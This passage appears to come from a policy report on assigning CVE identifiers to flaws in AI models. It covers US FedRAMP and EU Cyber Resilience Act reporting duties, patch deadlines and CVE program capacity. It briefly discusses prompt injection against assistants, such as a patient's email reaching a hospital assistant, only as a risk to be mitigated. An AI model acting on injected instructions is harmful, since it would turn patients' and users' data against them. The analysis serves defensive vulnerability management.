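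Vendors of hosted AI services could face similar duties through FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) made its new vulnerability rules mandatory from December 7, 2026, about six months earlier than it had planned. Services that need more time have until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any that do not comply.

### The EU's reporting duties

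Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's duty to report a vulnerability depends on whether attackers are exploiting it, not on whether it has a CVE identifier. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since September 11, 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available.

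These reports go to national incident-response teams and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that manufacturers must also inform affected users. The reporting duties already cover products that were on the market before the duties took effect.

Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that manufacturers have to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that somebody exploited it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration alone isn't enough. A CVE Record can warn customers earlier, because CNAs can assign an identifier before any attack.

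The act may also leave out some hosted assistants. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) says that software that runs remotely and is only accessed by the user is not necessarily covered. Remote processing counts if an installed product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it. A company could therefore have to report an exploited flaw in an assistant that people use through its phone app, but perhaps not if the same assistant were available only on a website.

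The act's main security requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Annex I, which cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment. A strict reading could keep many products with language models off the market, since developers know that attackers can exploit prompt injection. Because the requirement depends on a risk assessment, it may allow a product whose developer has limited the damage an attack can do, but regulators will have to decide how much protection is enough.

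A CVE Record would make it harder for a vendor to claim that it didn't know about a flaw. That could give vendors another reason to call a behavior "expected" and refuse an identifier, but it could also encourage them to limit what an assistant can do before they sell it.

### Whether an entry without a fix only creates non-compliance

The new US federal rules reduce but don't remove the conflict with repair deadlines that worried CERT/CC's analysts. An agency can change its deadline by taking a system off the internet. FedRAMP doesn't require cloud providers to fix a flaw completely once they have mitigated it enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet.

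Those options suit a web server better than an assistant that reads outside e-mail. The hospital could disconnect its assistant from the internet, but a patient's message would still reach the model through the mail system. The hospital would have to limit what the assistant can do with the message, and an auditor would have to accept that limit as sufficient mitigation.

Under CISA's guidance, agencies should install patches by default and contact CISA if they have severe difficulty doing so. Wiley Rein points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. Waiting for the next major upgrade may not help with a model flaw either, because the replacement model may have the same weakness.

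The consequences of missing a deadline depend on who misses it. CISA's earlier directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize them for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A cloud provider that breaks FedRAMP's rules could lose its federal customers. A private company that breaks its own policy may have to explain the open entry to auditors every year.

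Suppose a company uses 40 products with language models, and each has an identifier only because its model is vulnerable to prompt injection. If the company's policy accepts only a patch as a fix, its managers must approve 40 exceptions. If they review these every three months, they will make 160 approvals a year without making any product safer. An identifier for a particular data leak would be more useful, because the security team could remove the permission that allows the leak.

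The policy could also let a team mark a flaw as mitigated and set a date to recheck it. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) quotes Cerkovnik of CISA as telling security leaders to persuade their superiors that "not patching something, ever, is an option".

An entry can still be useful years later if a company records which of its systems the flaw affects. Spring and colleagues expected that links between machine-learning researchers and security teams would help repairs reach customers sooner once researchers found them. If a vendor eventually releases a more resistant model, a hospital with an accurate list of affected assistants can update them without having to find them first.

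### Whether the CVE program has the capacity

Most of the debate about the flood of reports in 2026 concerns software flaws found by AI, such as memory errors in an operating system, rather than flaws in AI models. A finding can be both, as when an AI tool discovers a prompt injection in a chatbot. But the number of flaws that AI tools find in other software doesn't show how many model flaws would need identifiers.

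The two kinds of flaw compete for the same people's time. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026 by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at once. Cerkovnik said the CVE program would "find a way to scale", but Katie Noble of Intel, a member of the program's board, said she didn't think it could keep up.

Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that the first four months of 2026 brought many inaccurate AI-generated vulnerability reports. Later reports were mostly valid, but the mistaken ones had become so convincing that maintainers might find it easier to make a change than to check whether the flaw was real. Making a change without checking is harder for a developer who would have to retrain a model.

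Model flaws might add few records. Even 500 a year, in line with Spring and colleagues' estimate, would equal about two days of new records at the September 2026 rate. But an analyst may need repeated tests and the vendor's help to confirm a model flaw. If 40 disputed model flaws reached CISA at once, its current caseload would grow by about a tenth, and each flaw might take longer to handle than an ordinary software bug.

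The CVE program has responded to the flood of vulnerability reports by giving OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. The pilot runs for an initial six months, and the program will then review its results, costs and risks. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings, and notify suppliers before publishing.

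The pilot preserves suppliers' right to decide first. OpenAI and Anthropic may not use it to assign an identifier to a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA, they must tell the supplier that it can choose one, and they can publish a record themselves after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. A small chatbot company that is not a CNA could have 72 hours to arrange an identifier for a flaw that Claude found in its product.

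The pilot's effect on flaws in the AI companies' own models is less clear. One sentence in the CVE Program's terms describes the aim as focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications", which could include the companies' own assistants, but most of the requirements are about dealing with other suppliers. The terms don't create an independent reviewer for flaws in their own products that OpenAI or Anthropic decline to give CVE identifiers.
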